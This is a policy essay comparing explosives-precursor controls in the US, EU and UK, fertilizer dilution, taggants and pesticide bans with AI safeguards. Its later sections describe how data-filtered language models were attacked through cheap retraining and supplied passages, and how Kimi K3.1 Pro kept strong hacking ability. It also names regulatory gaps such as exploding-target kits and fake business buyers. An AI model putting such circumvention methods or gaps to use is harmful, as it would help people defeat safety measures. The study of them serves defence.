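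In June 2019 CISA published a redacted technical assessment by Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, and invited comments on it. No new proposal followed. DHS's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025), published that September, lists the rule as a "long-term action" and gives the date of the next proposal as "To Be Determined". That was almost 18 years after the law and 14 after the proposed rule.

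The delay had more than one cause. The sponsors had avoided the hardest decision, where to set the threshold, by leaving it to an agency that then had to defend it against well-organised industries. Once the memory of 1995 had faded, no comparable lobby pushed to prevent a bombing that might never happen. An AI law that left a regulator to define a dangerous model could run into the same trouble, and because models change in months, a threshold that took 18 years to write would apply to systems nobody used any more.

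### The chemical facility programme and its end

Congress had more success regulating sites that store chemicals in bulk. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme, created in 2007, required sites to tell DHS if they held listed chemicals above set amounts. DHS then decided which sites were high-risk. High-risk sites had to meet 18 standards, on matters such as fences, alarms, staff checks and computer security, and inspectors visited to verify compliance.

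The programme was strongly tiered. By 2023 it had classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities, or 7%, as high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026). The remaining facilities had few duties under it.

Some sites changed tier on purpose. About 3,000 facilities got rid of the listed chemicals or reduced their stocks or concentrations below the thresholds, according to the National Academies. Some customers began ordering one chemical at a strength just under the limit. These changes were partly a success, since thieves can't steal a dangerous chemical from a site that no longer holds it. But officials set the thresholds with truck bombs in mind, and a stock below the threshold could still be enough for a bomb carried by hand. An AI developer could similarly keep its training compute just below a threshold, and the model might be nearly as capable as one just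 above it.

The programme also depended on companies reporting the chemicals they held. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The company that ran the depot had never told DHS that it held many tons of the chemical there.

From 2015, high-risk sites also had to arrange terrorist watchlist checks for staff and unescorted visitors who could reach dangerous chemicals or other critical areas. Only the government can run these checks, because companies can't see the list. When the programme ended, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people at a cost of about $500,000 a year, or only about $1 per person.

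Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), but a motion to take up the bill was blocked in the Senate. Senator Rand Paul argued that the rules burdened businesses, kept newcomers out of the industry and duplicated other agencies' rules. A 2021 GAO review gave some support to the claim of duplication, finding overlapping requirements in six of the eight other programmes it examined. It also found that exemptions left possible gaps at some sites.

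Many of the regulated companies wanted the programme back. A security director at Brenntag, a large chemical distributor, told Quartz that his firm would keep its security plans but that companies under financial pressure might not. Established firms may have had mixed motives, since they had already paid for fences and their smaller competitors might not have. But their main complaint was losing the watchlist checks, which they could not buy elsewhere.

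*Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) estimated that in the first four months companies had to decide whether to give about 36,000 people access without a check. Murray, who headed chemical security at CISA, based this on the 9,000 names a month that the agency had been vetting. HSToday published another CISA estimate of 41,000. The chemical industry's trade association later put the total above 80,000, in BIC Magazine's *Our chemical facilities are vulnerable to attack, ACC president says*. At 9,000 a month, the total would have passed 350,000 by late 2026, though many of those people will have changed jobs since.

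These figures are counts of missed checks, not of terrorists. In almost eight years, the checks had found "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties, and Murray wrote that CISA would likely have found another in those four months. That seems too strong, because ten people in almost eight years is a little over one a year, so the expected number in four months is less than 0.5. A possible tie also doesn't mean that someone was planning an attack. The checks may still have been worth the money, because they cost so little and may have deterred some people from applying.

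Congress had not revived the programme when GAO reported in September 2026. CISA offers free advice and site visits through a voluntary scheme called ChemLock. However, its active chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025, and it has cut back some of these services. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have staff checked voluntarily. CISA disagreed, although its officials described the lack of checks as a significant risk.

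### What the National Academies advised in 2018

The study that DHS had requested from the National Academies covered more than ammonium nitrate. Its committee identified 28 precursors and sorted them by three equally weighted criteria: whether someone could use the chemical in both vehicle bombs and smaller bombs that a person carries, whether bombers had used it before, and whether it could serve as the basis of a main charge without other specific chemicals.

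The committee put ten chemicals in Group A, the highest priority. Nine of them met all three tests, including ammonium nitrate and hydrogen peroxide, which people also use to bleach hair and clean pools. The tenth failed the test of past use, but the committee included it partly because it expected a future threat. It put ten more, including sulphur, in Group B for meeting two tests, and eight in Group C for meeting one. The committee warned that any chemical in the lower groups could become more important as bombers adapted.

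The committee also argued against the 2007 law's approach, concluding that controls on ammonium nitrate alone could not adequately reduce the threat. A rule on one chemical leaves the alternatives on sale, and bombers have switched before, most clearly in Northern Ireland. A shift to another material, method or target after a government restricts one is called displacement. A restriction can still be useful, since the second choice may be weaker or harder to use, but a rule on one chemical leaves bombers an easy alternative.

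The committee next traced the chemicals from factory to customer. Only six American plants made ammonium nitrate, but thousands of farm suppliers sold it, and other shops sold products that contained it. Most federal rules applied to factories, bulk storage and transport, and none required shops to ask customers for identification or a reason for buying. Online sales worried the committee most, because the seller never meets the customer and nobody adds up purchases from different shops.

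Exploding-target kits were a particularly difficult gap in regulation. Sport shooters buy these kits, mix the two components and shoot the mixture, which explodes. Neither component is legally an explosive before mixing, so ATF does not regulate the sale, and shooters who mix a kit for their own use don't need a manufacturing licence. The committee linked kits to the 2016 bombings in New York and New Jersey. Some states required a permit to buy the kits, and others required one only to mix or detonate them. The committee suggested that Congress could extend ATF's definition of explosives to cover the kits or give DHS power over their sale. Ammonium nitrate producers told the committee that they did not supply the kits' makers, and the committee could not find out who did.

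The committee compared four options for shops in general. Three would add a restriction on private buyers, and all four would include training, reporting and inspections.

| Option | What a private buyer would face | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | No purchases of the listed products | Blocks the most purchases and is simple to run | Stops legitimate hobbies and sales, and gives bombers the most reason to switch |
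| Licence | A background check, and perhaps proof of need | Gives the best information and some early warning | Costs the most to administer |
| Purchase registry | Identification and a signature at each sale | Interferes least with legitimate buyers | Blocks the fewest purchases |
| Strengthened current practice | No new restriction | Avoids new barriers to buying | Relies on existing controls and alert staff |

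A registry did not rank above a licence on any of the benefits, so on security grounds alone the choice was between a licence and a ban. The ban was the cheapest to run but caused the greatest loss to legitimate users, and the National Academies found no option that was clearly best. The committee could rank the options on a given point but could not say how far apart they were, and it compared what they would enable authorities to do rather than how many deaths they would prevent. It asked DHS for a fuller analysis. The European Union already used bans, licences and registries, so it was the obvious place to look for evidence.

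One weakness of the comparison is that all of the new restrictions treat businesses alike, requiring only proof that the buyer is one. The committee partly recognised this, naming Oklahoma City and the 2011 Oslo bombing as cases in which the attackers had posed as commercial buyers. Against such attackers, the seller's ability to recognise a fake business matters more than the choice between a ban, a licence and a registry for hobbyists. Companies that give vetted organisations access to stronger AI models also have to recognise fake organisations, a need that GAO demonstrated for radioactive materials by using invented companies.

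### Thirty years with few large bombings

By 2018 the United States had gone 23 years without another bombing on the scale of Oklahoma City. The ammonium nitrate rule did not contribute to this because it never came into force. The facility programme began in 2007, so it could not have prevented bombings in the first twelve of those years.

The gap is also less surprising than it sounds. The National Academies mention three major American attacks with homemade explosives up to 1995: the University of Wisconsin in 1970, the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City. That is about one every nine years over 26 years. If attacks had continued at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next 23 years would have been about 7%. But a count that starts and ends with a bombing exaggerates the rate. Using the average interval between the attacks, about 12 years, raises the chance to roughly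 15%. A gap that long would be unusual by chance, but it doesn't prove that anything changed.

Something other than access to chemicals may well have changed. The FBI put far more effort into domestic extremists after 1995, and into terrorism generally after 2001. Attackers also had alternatives to homemade explosives. Most American explosives incidents involve commercial explosives, gunpowder or fireworks material rather than homemade mixtures. The Boston Marathon bombers, who killed three people and injured more than 260 in 2013, used powder of the kind found in fireworks. Other attackers used guns or vehicles. The National Academies noted that an attack might not happen because a control worked, because such attacks are rare anyway, or because the terrorists did something else.

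There have still been bombings since then. On Christmas Day 2020, a man blew up a motorhome in Nashville after broadcasting a warning, killing himself and damaging dozens of buildings. In May 2025, another man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Federal prosecutors charged an acquaintance with shipping him a large amount of ammonium nitrate. The 2011 proposal would have required both men to register, which might have deterred them. The watchlist check would have stopped them only if they were already on the list.

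The rule could still have been worth its cost, even if its benefit was too rare to show up in the record within a working lifetime. Government economists often ask how many attacks a security rule must prevent to cover its cost. Suppose this rule cost $50 million a year and officials valued each life saved at $13 million, close to the figure the Transportation Department uses. The deaths in Oklahoma City would then amount to a loss of about $2.2 billion, so the rule would break even if it prevented one such attack every 44 years.

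Officials can more easily measure whether a control operates as intended, for example by attempting test purchases or counting the faults that inspectors find. Inspectors in the facility programme made about 160 visits a month and found a security gap on more than a third of them. The programme's sudden end also gave the government a chance to measure how many sites relaxed their security once it was no longer required. However, CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects of ending the programme, and it no longer keeps the old data in a form that auditors could readily review.

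## Ban, licence and report: explosives precursors in the European Union

When the National Academies compared a ban, a licence and a purchase registry on paper in 2018, European governments had been running all three for more than three years. Regulation 98/2013, the EU's first law on explosives precursors, began to apply in September 2014 and let each member state choose among them for private buyers. Regulation 2019/1148 replaced it on 1 February 2021 and has no registry option, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2020), the EU's executive.

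### One purchase

A hobbyist in Sweden who restores old furniture may want hydrogen peroxide to bleach the wood. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), the rules for buying it depend on its strength and on who the buyer is.

| Strength of hydrogen peroxide | Private buyer, country with a ban | Private buyer, country with licences | Business with a need for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12% | Open sale | Open sale | Open sale |
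| Over 12%, up to 35% | Not allowed | Licence | Signed details and a stated use |
| Over 35% | Not allowed | Not allowed | Signed details and a stated use |

Each substance on the law's restricted list has a concentration limit for the general public, which for hydrogen peroxide is 12% by weight. Some substances also have a second, higher limit, and a member state may license private buyers up to that limit.

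A separate list covers chemicals that anyone may buy at any strength, without a licence or signature. Sellers must still report suspicious transactions involving these chemicals or weak concentrations of restricted ones. Banning every product that contains a precursor would be impractical, since shampoo, carpet cleaner and nail polish remover can all contain one.

Sweden licenses four substances, so the furniture restorer can apply for a licence there. Belgium has a ban, so there they would be limited to 12%. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists bans in 16 EU countries and licensing in eight. Portugal licenses only one substance. For Austria, Germany and Spain, the list gives only the name of the national law.

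The Swedish authority must consider whether the applicant needs the stronger product, whether a weaker one or a different chemical would do, how they will store it, and whether they have criminal convictions anywhere in the EU. Other member states have ten working days to answer a request for criminal records. If the authority has reasonable grounds to doubt the stated purpose, it must refuse. A licence lasts at most three years and may cover a single purchase.

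The seller checks the buyer's identity and licence and writes the amount sold on the licence, so the next seller can see what the buyer has already bought. American vendors of Category 3 radioactive sources had no such record, so GAO's invented companies could order from two of them.

### When the buyer is a business

A professional restorer needs no licence. The seller asks for proof of identity, the company's name, address and registration number, its line of business and the intended use of the chemical, then judges whether that use fits the business. The seller must keep this information for 18 months but need not ask again within a year unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones. Farmers count as professionals even if they farm part-time on a small plot.

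These checks are much lighter than the ones on a hobbyist. No authority looks into the company's background beforehand, and no document shows a seller what the company has bought elsewhere. This makes sense because factories and farms use these chemicals constantly, and a licence for every order would be a serious burden. But Anders Behring Breivik, who bombed Oslo's government quarter in 2011, had registered a farming business and rented a farm before ordering fertilizer, so he could have answered most of the questions on the form. The check would probably stop someone who simply claims to be a farmer, but not someone willing to spend months setting up a farming business as cover.

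### Marketplaces and the 24-hour report

The European Union treats an online shop like any other seller. An online marketplace, which connects buyers with other people's shops, has lighter duties. It must tell its sellers about the rules and take measures to help them check licences and business details. It must also have a way to detect suspicious transactions, and must report them itself.

A deal is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds to think the chemical is meant for making explosives illegally. The law gives examples, such as a customer who can't plausibly explain what the product is for or who wants an unusual quantity. The seller may refuse the sale and must report the deal even if the customer leaves without buying. Reports go to a national contact point that is open day and night. They are due within 24 hours of when the seller comes to consider the deal suspicious, so the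 deadline never starts for a seller who doesn't become suspicious.

Reports of this kind have led to arrests. In spring 2015, staff at a hardware shop in Frankfurt told the police about a couple who had bought hydrogen peroxide and given a false name. The police watched the couple, arrested them on 30 April, found a pipe bomb in their home, and called off a large cycling race planned for the next day. The following year a court sentenced the husband to two and a half years in prison for weapons, explosives and forgery offences, but did not find that he had been planning an attack.

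A report is only useful if somebody follows it up. Months before the Oslo bombing, Norwegian customs gave the country's security service a list of people who had bought from a Polish online chemical seller. The list included Breivik, but the service had not looked into him by the time he attacked.

A shop assistant also has only one conversation and one order to judge a customer by, while a company that hosts an AI model can look at a user's earlier requests.

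### Why the first law lasted six years

The 2013 law had the same two lists and the same basic duty to report. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), written to support replacing that law, found that terrorists could still get precursors and that honest companies faced seemingly disproportionate obstacles.

Both problems came partly from letting each country choose among bans, licences and registries. Someone could show identification and sign for a product in one country, then take it to another where it was illegal to own, and travellers rarely meet a customs check at the EU's internal borders. A company selling across the EU had to follow different rules in each market. The European Commission also blamed poor awareness among sellers, weak enforcement and unclear wording.

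The 2019 law removed the registry option, and France, which had let private buyers register, switched to a ban in 2021. The law also spelled out the duties of online marketplaces, added the checks on business customers, moved one common acid from the reportable list to the restricted one, and replaced a duty to report "without delay" with the 24-hour deadline. States can still choose between bans and licences, so the first problem is smaller but remains. The Commission still lists Slovakia as having a "licensing and registration regime" under a 2014 act, and notes that it has received no further information.

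Terrorist attacks created the strongest pressure for a new law. The European Commission wrote that homemade explosives had been used in "the vast majority" of terrorist attacks in the EU and had caused most of the deaths. Its examples were the Madrid and London bombings of 2004 and 2005, the Paris and Brussels attacks of 2015 and 2016, and the 2017 attacks in Manchester and at Parsons Green Underground station in London.

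This overstates the case. The Madrid bombers, who killed more people than any of the others, used commercial dynamite stolen from a mine, so the failure there was in guarding licensed explosives. Gunmen shot nearly all of the 130 people who died in Paris, where the failure was mostly in keeping rifles from terrorists. Homemade bombs killed a total of 106 people in the other three attacks, in London, Brussels and Manchester, not counting the bombers. This is still a strong reason to control precursors.

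### What the record can show

In a 2017 report, the Commission assessed the first law fairly positively. It said that fewer precursors were on the market, partly because some manufacturers had stopped making them, and that authorities were receiving more reports of suspicious transactions, losses and thefts. Companies had not reported serious disruption or financial losses. A year later, the Commission stressed the burden on companies that trade across borders. Both can be true, since a rule can be inconvenient without costing a firm much.

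We can't tell from these results how many attacks the law prevented. More reports could mean that more people were trying to make bombs, or that shop staff had become more alert. A drop in licences could mean that hobbyists had switched to weaker products, had given up, or were buying illegally. Lower availability is better evidence, but a bomber needs only one seller. Even the Frankfurt case, about as good a result as a reporting system can produce, doesn't clearly count as an attack prevented, because the court could not establish that one was coming.

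Attack statistics are also a poor measure of the law's effect. Using figures from the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of attacks kept by American researchers, the European Commission put the cost of terrorist bombings in the EU at €778.8 million in 2015 and €586.3 million in 2016, far above earlier years. The obvious explanation is the campaign by Islamic State, but a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the first law, which began to apply in September 2014, had made things much worse.

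The same assessment wrongly claims that every terrorist attack in the EU using explosives since 2000 killed at least one person. In 2009, for example, the Basque group ETA blew up a van outside a police barracks in Burgos, injuring dozens of people and killing nobody. Perhaps someone had filtered these data to leave only deadly attacks, in which case the chart can't show whether bombings were becoming more or less lethal.

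The European Commission's 2025 page gives no example of an attack with homemade explosives since the EU adopted the second law. Its latest example is a bombing in Lyon in May 2019, four weeks before the adoption. The law may not be the reason, because Islamic State lost the last of its territory that March and many later attackers used knives or vehicles. Some may have done so because explosives had become harder to make, though using a knife has always been easier. *ProtectEU* (2026), the Commission's counter-terrorism agenda, reports that terrorist incidents of all kinds rose from 57 in 2019 to 120 in 2023 and fell back to 58 in 2024. No change in the precursor rules explains the rise or the fall.

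Comparing the 24 countries with bans or licences would probably not show which system works better, because deadly bombings are so rare that most of these countries would have none under either. Governments that fear attacks may also be more likely to choose a ban, and a bomber can buy precursors in one country and attack in another.

The European Commission said it could not give details of attacks involving precursors because doing so might expose weaknesses or harm investigations. That is reasonable, but the public then has to take the best evidence on trust, as American farmers did when officials would not share the tests behind a fertilizer threshold.

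The European record supports the weak reading of the claim about AI. For more than a decade, ordinary people have continued to buy diluted versions of chemicals whose concentrated versions are restricted for them, and industry has continued to use the concentrated ones. The record offers little support for the strong reading.

### Britain's licence

Britain chose licensing under the 2013 law and kept it after leaving the EU. In England, Scotland and Wales, a private buyer applies to the Home Office, the interior ministry, for an Explosives Precursors and Poisons licence, which also covers highly toxic chemicals. Applicants state which chemicals they want, why, and where they will keep them, and disclose criminal convictions and relevant health conditions. Possessing a restricted chemical without a licence can lead to two years in prison.

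The British and EU schemes differ mainly in how much discretion they give officials. EU law sets the maximum strength that any country may license and rules out licences for some substances. British law has no general ceiling, but the Home Office can limit the strength and quantity in each licence. The British scheme can more easily accommodate the rare hobbyist with an unusual need, but it depends more on officials making the right decision.

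The licence had been in force for more than two years when the Manchester and Parsons Green bombers attacked in 2017. The Parsons Green bomber, a teenager, had bought a restricted chemical online. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded in 2018 that the system for regulating and reporting such purchases was out of date. Licensing doesn't work if sellers never ask for the licence, and the Commission was finding the same weakness across the EU. Since October 2023, British law has also required sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours and has put duties on online marketplaces, so the British and EU schemes are now more alike than they were when Britain was a member.

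### The revision that has not arrived

The Commission began preparing another revision in July 2024. In a notice reproduced in Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that follows EU legislation, it promised to address "the shortcomings identified by the evaluation" and perhaps to cover other high-risk chemicals that someone could use in an attack. The evaluation was still under way sixteen months later, so the Commission had evidently concluded that the law had shortcomings before the evaluation was complete, though officials who receive the reports may well have known of some already.

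In a public consultation that closed in June 2025, the Commission asked how serious the threat from "alternative explosives precursors" was and how governments might control them, which suggests that it is worried about them. The law applies only to listed substances, so a bomber who finds an unlisted one faces neither a licence requirement nor a report. The Commission can adjust limits and extend the reportable list without a full new law, but closing another chemical to the public requires new legislation. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)710* (2023) indicates that it had not used these powers to change the lists by November 2023.

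*ProtectEU* (2025), the European Commission's internal security strategy, promised a proposal in 2026. In February 2026 the Commission said that it "is reviewing" the law. In September its web page still described the evaluation as under way and showed no findings or sign of a proposal. The previous revision took almost three years from the Commission's proposal until the new rules applied. At that pace, a proposal published at the end of December 2026 would not change what a shop can sell until about October 2029.

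## Making the common version less dangerous

The EU's concentration limits control who may buy the strong version of a chemical. A government can also require reformulation, a change to the version that everyone buys. If it works, shops don't have to check their customers. Its success depends mostly on how hard it is to turn the safer version back into the dangerous one.

### Diluted fertilizer in Northern Ireland

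The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, began its bombing campaign around 1971 with dynamite stolen from quarries and mines. When government restrictions made dynamite harder to get, the group used a weedkiller. The government then made manufacturers dilute the weedkiller, and the group moved on to ammonium nitrate, which many farms kept in large amounts (National Academies, *Precursor Chemicals Used to Make Homemade Explosives*, 2018).

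In 1972 a law banned people from possessing ammonium nitrate fertilizer with more than 27.5% nitrogen. Farmers switched to a product that was 79% ammonium nitrate and 21% ground limestone, which tests had shown to be useless in the bombers' existing mixture. Ordinary ammonium nitrate fertilizer contains about 34.5% nitrogen, so farmers needed about a quarter more of the new product to give a field the same amount of nitrogen.

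The IRA's chemists soon found a way around the dilution, but the method took time and skill. Some of the material the authorities seized was only 60% ammonium nitrate, weaker than the fertilizer the bomb-makers had started with. In 1991, after about 19 years, the group discovered an easier way to use the diluted product. Four large bombs in London and Manchester then killed six people and caused hundreds of millions of pounds' worth of damage between 1992 and 1996.

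The National Academies judged that the limit had "some limited effect" because it slowed production and excluded the least capable bomb-makers. The same study concluded that controlling one chemical at a time had let the group keep causing the same amount of damage. Both findings can be true, since a large organisation needs only a few good bomb-makers. Deaths in the conflict fell from almost 500 in 1972 to around 110 in 1977, but most victims were shot, and army and police tactics also changed in those years, so the totals don't show whether the limit worked.

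The controls may also have made individual bombs bigger. Fertilizer bombs were too heavy to carry by hand, and the National Academies blame the earlier restrictions for the IRA's development of the vehicle bomb. That probably overstates the restrictions' role, because bombers had used vehicles long before, including a horse-drawn wagon on Wall Street in 1920. Still, a government that restricts one material should consider how dangerous the likely substitutes are.

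Dilution is a reasonable way to delay bombers and discourage the less able ones, but it is not enough on its own to stop anyone patient. Breivik made the 2011 Oslo bomb partly from diluted fertilizer after months of preparation, even though he worked alone and dilution should work better against people who have no chemist to help them. Taliban bomb-makers in Afghanistan also learned to use diluted fertilizer, in years rather than the decades the IRA had needed.

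After the Oklahoma City bombing, Americans looked for a better additive than limestone. The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), a study ordered by Congress, found no practical additive that would stop the fertilizer from exploding. An inventor had patented an additive in 1968 but tested it only on small amounts of fertilizer. When researchers later tested larger amounts, the treated fertilizer exploded. The panel also warned that a high concentration of any additive might cost too much and make the fertilizer less useful.

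The panel therefore advised against requiring additives in the bulk fertilizer that farms use. It recommended that shops selling packaged fertilizer either sell only mixtures that could not explode or ask buyers for identification and keep records.

### Uranium that needs a factory to restore

Dilution is a much stronger safeguard against misuse for uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors use low-enriched fuel containing 3% to 5% uranium-235, while nuclear weapons generally use about 90%. The two forms are chemically almost identical, so separating them usually takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. Fewer than 20 countries have an enrichment plant.

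Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. The fuel worked normally in American power stations, but a terrorist group that stole some could not have turned it back into bomb material.

Low enrichment can be nearly perfect protection against a terrorist group but only a delay for a government with its own enrichment plant. Enriching uranium to 5% takes well over half the work of reaching weapons grade, so inspectors track low-enriched uranium too.

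### Tracers in explosives

Manufacturers can also help police trace explosives by adding taggants, tiny coded particles that identify who made an explosive and when. After a bombing, investigators would collect particles from the debris, read the code, and use sales records to follow the explosive towards its last legal owner. Supporters hoped that taggants would also deter bombers, but the National Research Council's *Taggants for Preblast and Postblast Identification of Explosives* (1998) found no evidence that they did.

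3M developed the best-tested tracer, a plastic chip with layers of different colours. In the late 1970s, American manufacturers made more than 6 million pounds (2,700 tonnes) of explosives containing it, which miners used in their normal work. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in a 1980 study that tracers would help solve most significant bombings with commercial explosives or gunpowder, but might not help against the most sophisticated bombers. The office thought a scheme that left out gunpowder would be of limited use because so many pipe bombs contained it. Congress stopped paying for the research, and when it ordered the later study in 1996, it told the panel to leave gunpowder out.

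Switzerland has required tracers in some commercial explosives since 1980. Of 254 bombings there between 1984 and 1994, investigators found tracers in 63. They solved 44% of those cases (about 28) and 16% of the others (about 31). The tracers may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups probably involved different kinds of bomber. Someone who uses a commercial explosive has bought or stolen it from a business that keeps records, whereas homemade explosives leave no such trail.

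American manufacturers objected on safety grounds. Laboratories had found that the 3M tracer might react dangerously with one type of TNT mixture and one smokeless powder. After an explosion at an Arkansas explosives plant in 1979, plaintiffs blamed tracers in a lawsuit. The parties settled, and the 1998 panel could not establish whether the explosive had contained any tracers.

Mining companies and their customers worried about contamination. Tracer particles from a quarry could survive in wallboard, for example, and mislead investigators if they turned up in the rubble of a bombed building. Cost was another problem, since the United States used more than 5 billion pounds of commercial explosives a year, most of which sold for 10 to 15 cents a pound. The panel concluded that the likely benefits did not justify the cost of requiring tracers, but it wanted research to continue in case bombings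 increased.

Governments did agree on a narrower use of additives. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, killing 270 people, 39 countries signed a 1991 convention that requires manufacturers to add a chemical to plastic explosives that gives off a vapour, so that airport equipment can detect a bomb before it explodes. The additive is worth its cost there because plastic explosives are a small, expensive part of the market and a few pounds can bring down an airliner. It can't help with homemade explosives or old unmarked stocks, so the panel gave priority to equipment that detects unmarked explosives.

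### Leaving dangerous text out of training

AI developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the knowledge in place for anyone who retrains it. A closer equivalent of reformulation is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with a text model of 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The researchers, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), trained several versions from scratch and removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. In their two-stage filter, a program searched each document for listed terms such as "pathogen" and passed any document with at least two to a small AI model, which judged whether to keep it. A stricter filter removed everything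 the first stage had flagged, including some harmless biology. This was about 8% of documents in the main training phase and 9% in a later one.

The team measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology closely related to dangerous knowledge. Models can do well on such questions without knowing the subject. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

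The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models twice over on about 24,000 documents on those subjects, or about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout the 10,000 steps of retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights, whereas earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid another safeguard tested for comparison.

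The attack was still cheap. Renting two processors for the roughly 17 hours it took, at $4 an hour each, would cost around $140. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the set they used, together with related material, cost its creators more than $200,000. That obstacle may shrink as AI makes expert writing cheaper. A stronger attack might also succeed, just as the patented fertilizer failed in larger tests.

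Filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so filtering gave no protection against a user who could supply the missing information. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and a supplied passage.

The researchers point out that a person who can find such a passage could simply read it, so the model might add little. This argument is fair for simple facts but less convincing for a capable model that could explain a difficult paper to a beginner or work out why an experiment had failed.

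### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied a similar idea to a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks but kept general coding. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

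*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of how often a model can exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the gain. This met Moonshot's own standard for success, because the released model scored below an open-weight rival and the uncut version would have scored above it. But the public still received a far better hacking tool than K3.

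AISI tested the released model on three simulated computer networks and found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach this level. Neither model completed the hardest network AISI tried.

The cuts may have done little partly because they came late. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the new model started with whatever hacking knowledge was already in K3. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models from scratch.

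How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Knowledge about a particular virus comes from a fairly small set of documents, which a filter can find. Hacking relies heavily on reading code, spotting mistakes and working through long tasks, which are skills programmers want from the model. Moonshot also argues that open-weight models help organisations find and fix flaws in their own software. Removing all the skills useful for attack would remove much of that benefit too.

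### The effort of restoring the dangerous form

| Safer version | What it takes to restore the dangerous form | What the next person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Diluted fertilizer | Time and some skill | The method, and the work of preparing each bomb's material |
| Low-enriched uranium | An enrichment plant | Access to an enrichment plant |
| Model trained on filtered biology data | More retraining than the 10,000 steps tested, or the missing information | A copy of the retrained model, or the same information |
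| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unknown, but the released model is already a strong hacker | A copy of the retrained model |

On this comparison, training-data filtering is closer to fertilizer than to uranium. It makes misuse harder, mostly for people with little skill or money, but undoing it doesn't require anything as large as an enrichment plant. It is weaker than diluted fertilizer in one respect, because a single capable person could retrain a model and share copies with everyone else. Filtering is still worth doing where the dangerous knowledge is narrow and ordinary users lose little, as seems to have been the case in the biology experiment.

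Filtering could be more useful for hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave dangerous biological information out of the model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users can search. A vaccine researcher would then get full answers from the same model that everyone else uses, and the provider could withdraw access to the database at any time.

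## Does restricting the means reduce deaths? Pesticides and other measured cases

Researchers can study far more deaths from suicide than from bombings. More than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, and pesticides account for roughly 14% to 20% of those deaths, mostly in farming districts of Asia where families keep pesticides at home. When a government there bans a pesticide, researchers can compare thousands of deaths from before and after the ban.

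Public health researchers use the term "means restriction" for reducing deaths by making a lethal method harder to obtain, without changing anyone's motives. The pesticide bans are a good test of both means restriction and tiered access because they mostly removed the most toxic products and left farmers with many others.

### Sri Lanka bans its most toxic pesticides

Sri Lanka's suicide rate rose from 17 per 100,000 people in 1977 to 47 in 1995, one of the highest rates in the world, according to *Policymaking ‘under the radar’*, a study of the country's pesticide policy. About 80% of suicides in the mid-1990s involved pesticides. The Registrar of Pesticides, an official who controls which products companies may import, used that power in stages.

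| Years | Products banned | Suicides per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1995 | Those in the World Health Organization's most hazardous class, Class I | 47 in 1995 |
| 1998 | Endosulfan, an insecticide from the class below | 24 in 2005 |
| 2008–2011 | Paraquat, a weedkiller, and two insecticides | 18 in 2011, 14 in 2015 |

The 2011 and 2015 rates are age-adjusted, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the fall is far too large for the adjustment to matter much.

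The registrar banned endosulfan because people had turned to it as a substitute for the Class I products the registrar had already removed. Hospital figures that Darren Roberts and colleagues published in 2003 show that deaths from endosulfan rose from one in 1994 to 50 in 1998. Three years after the ban, the number had fallen to three.

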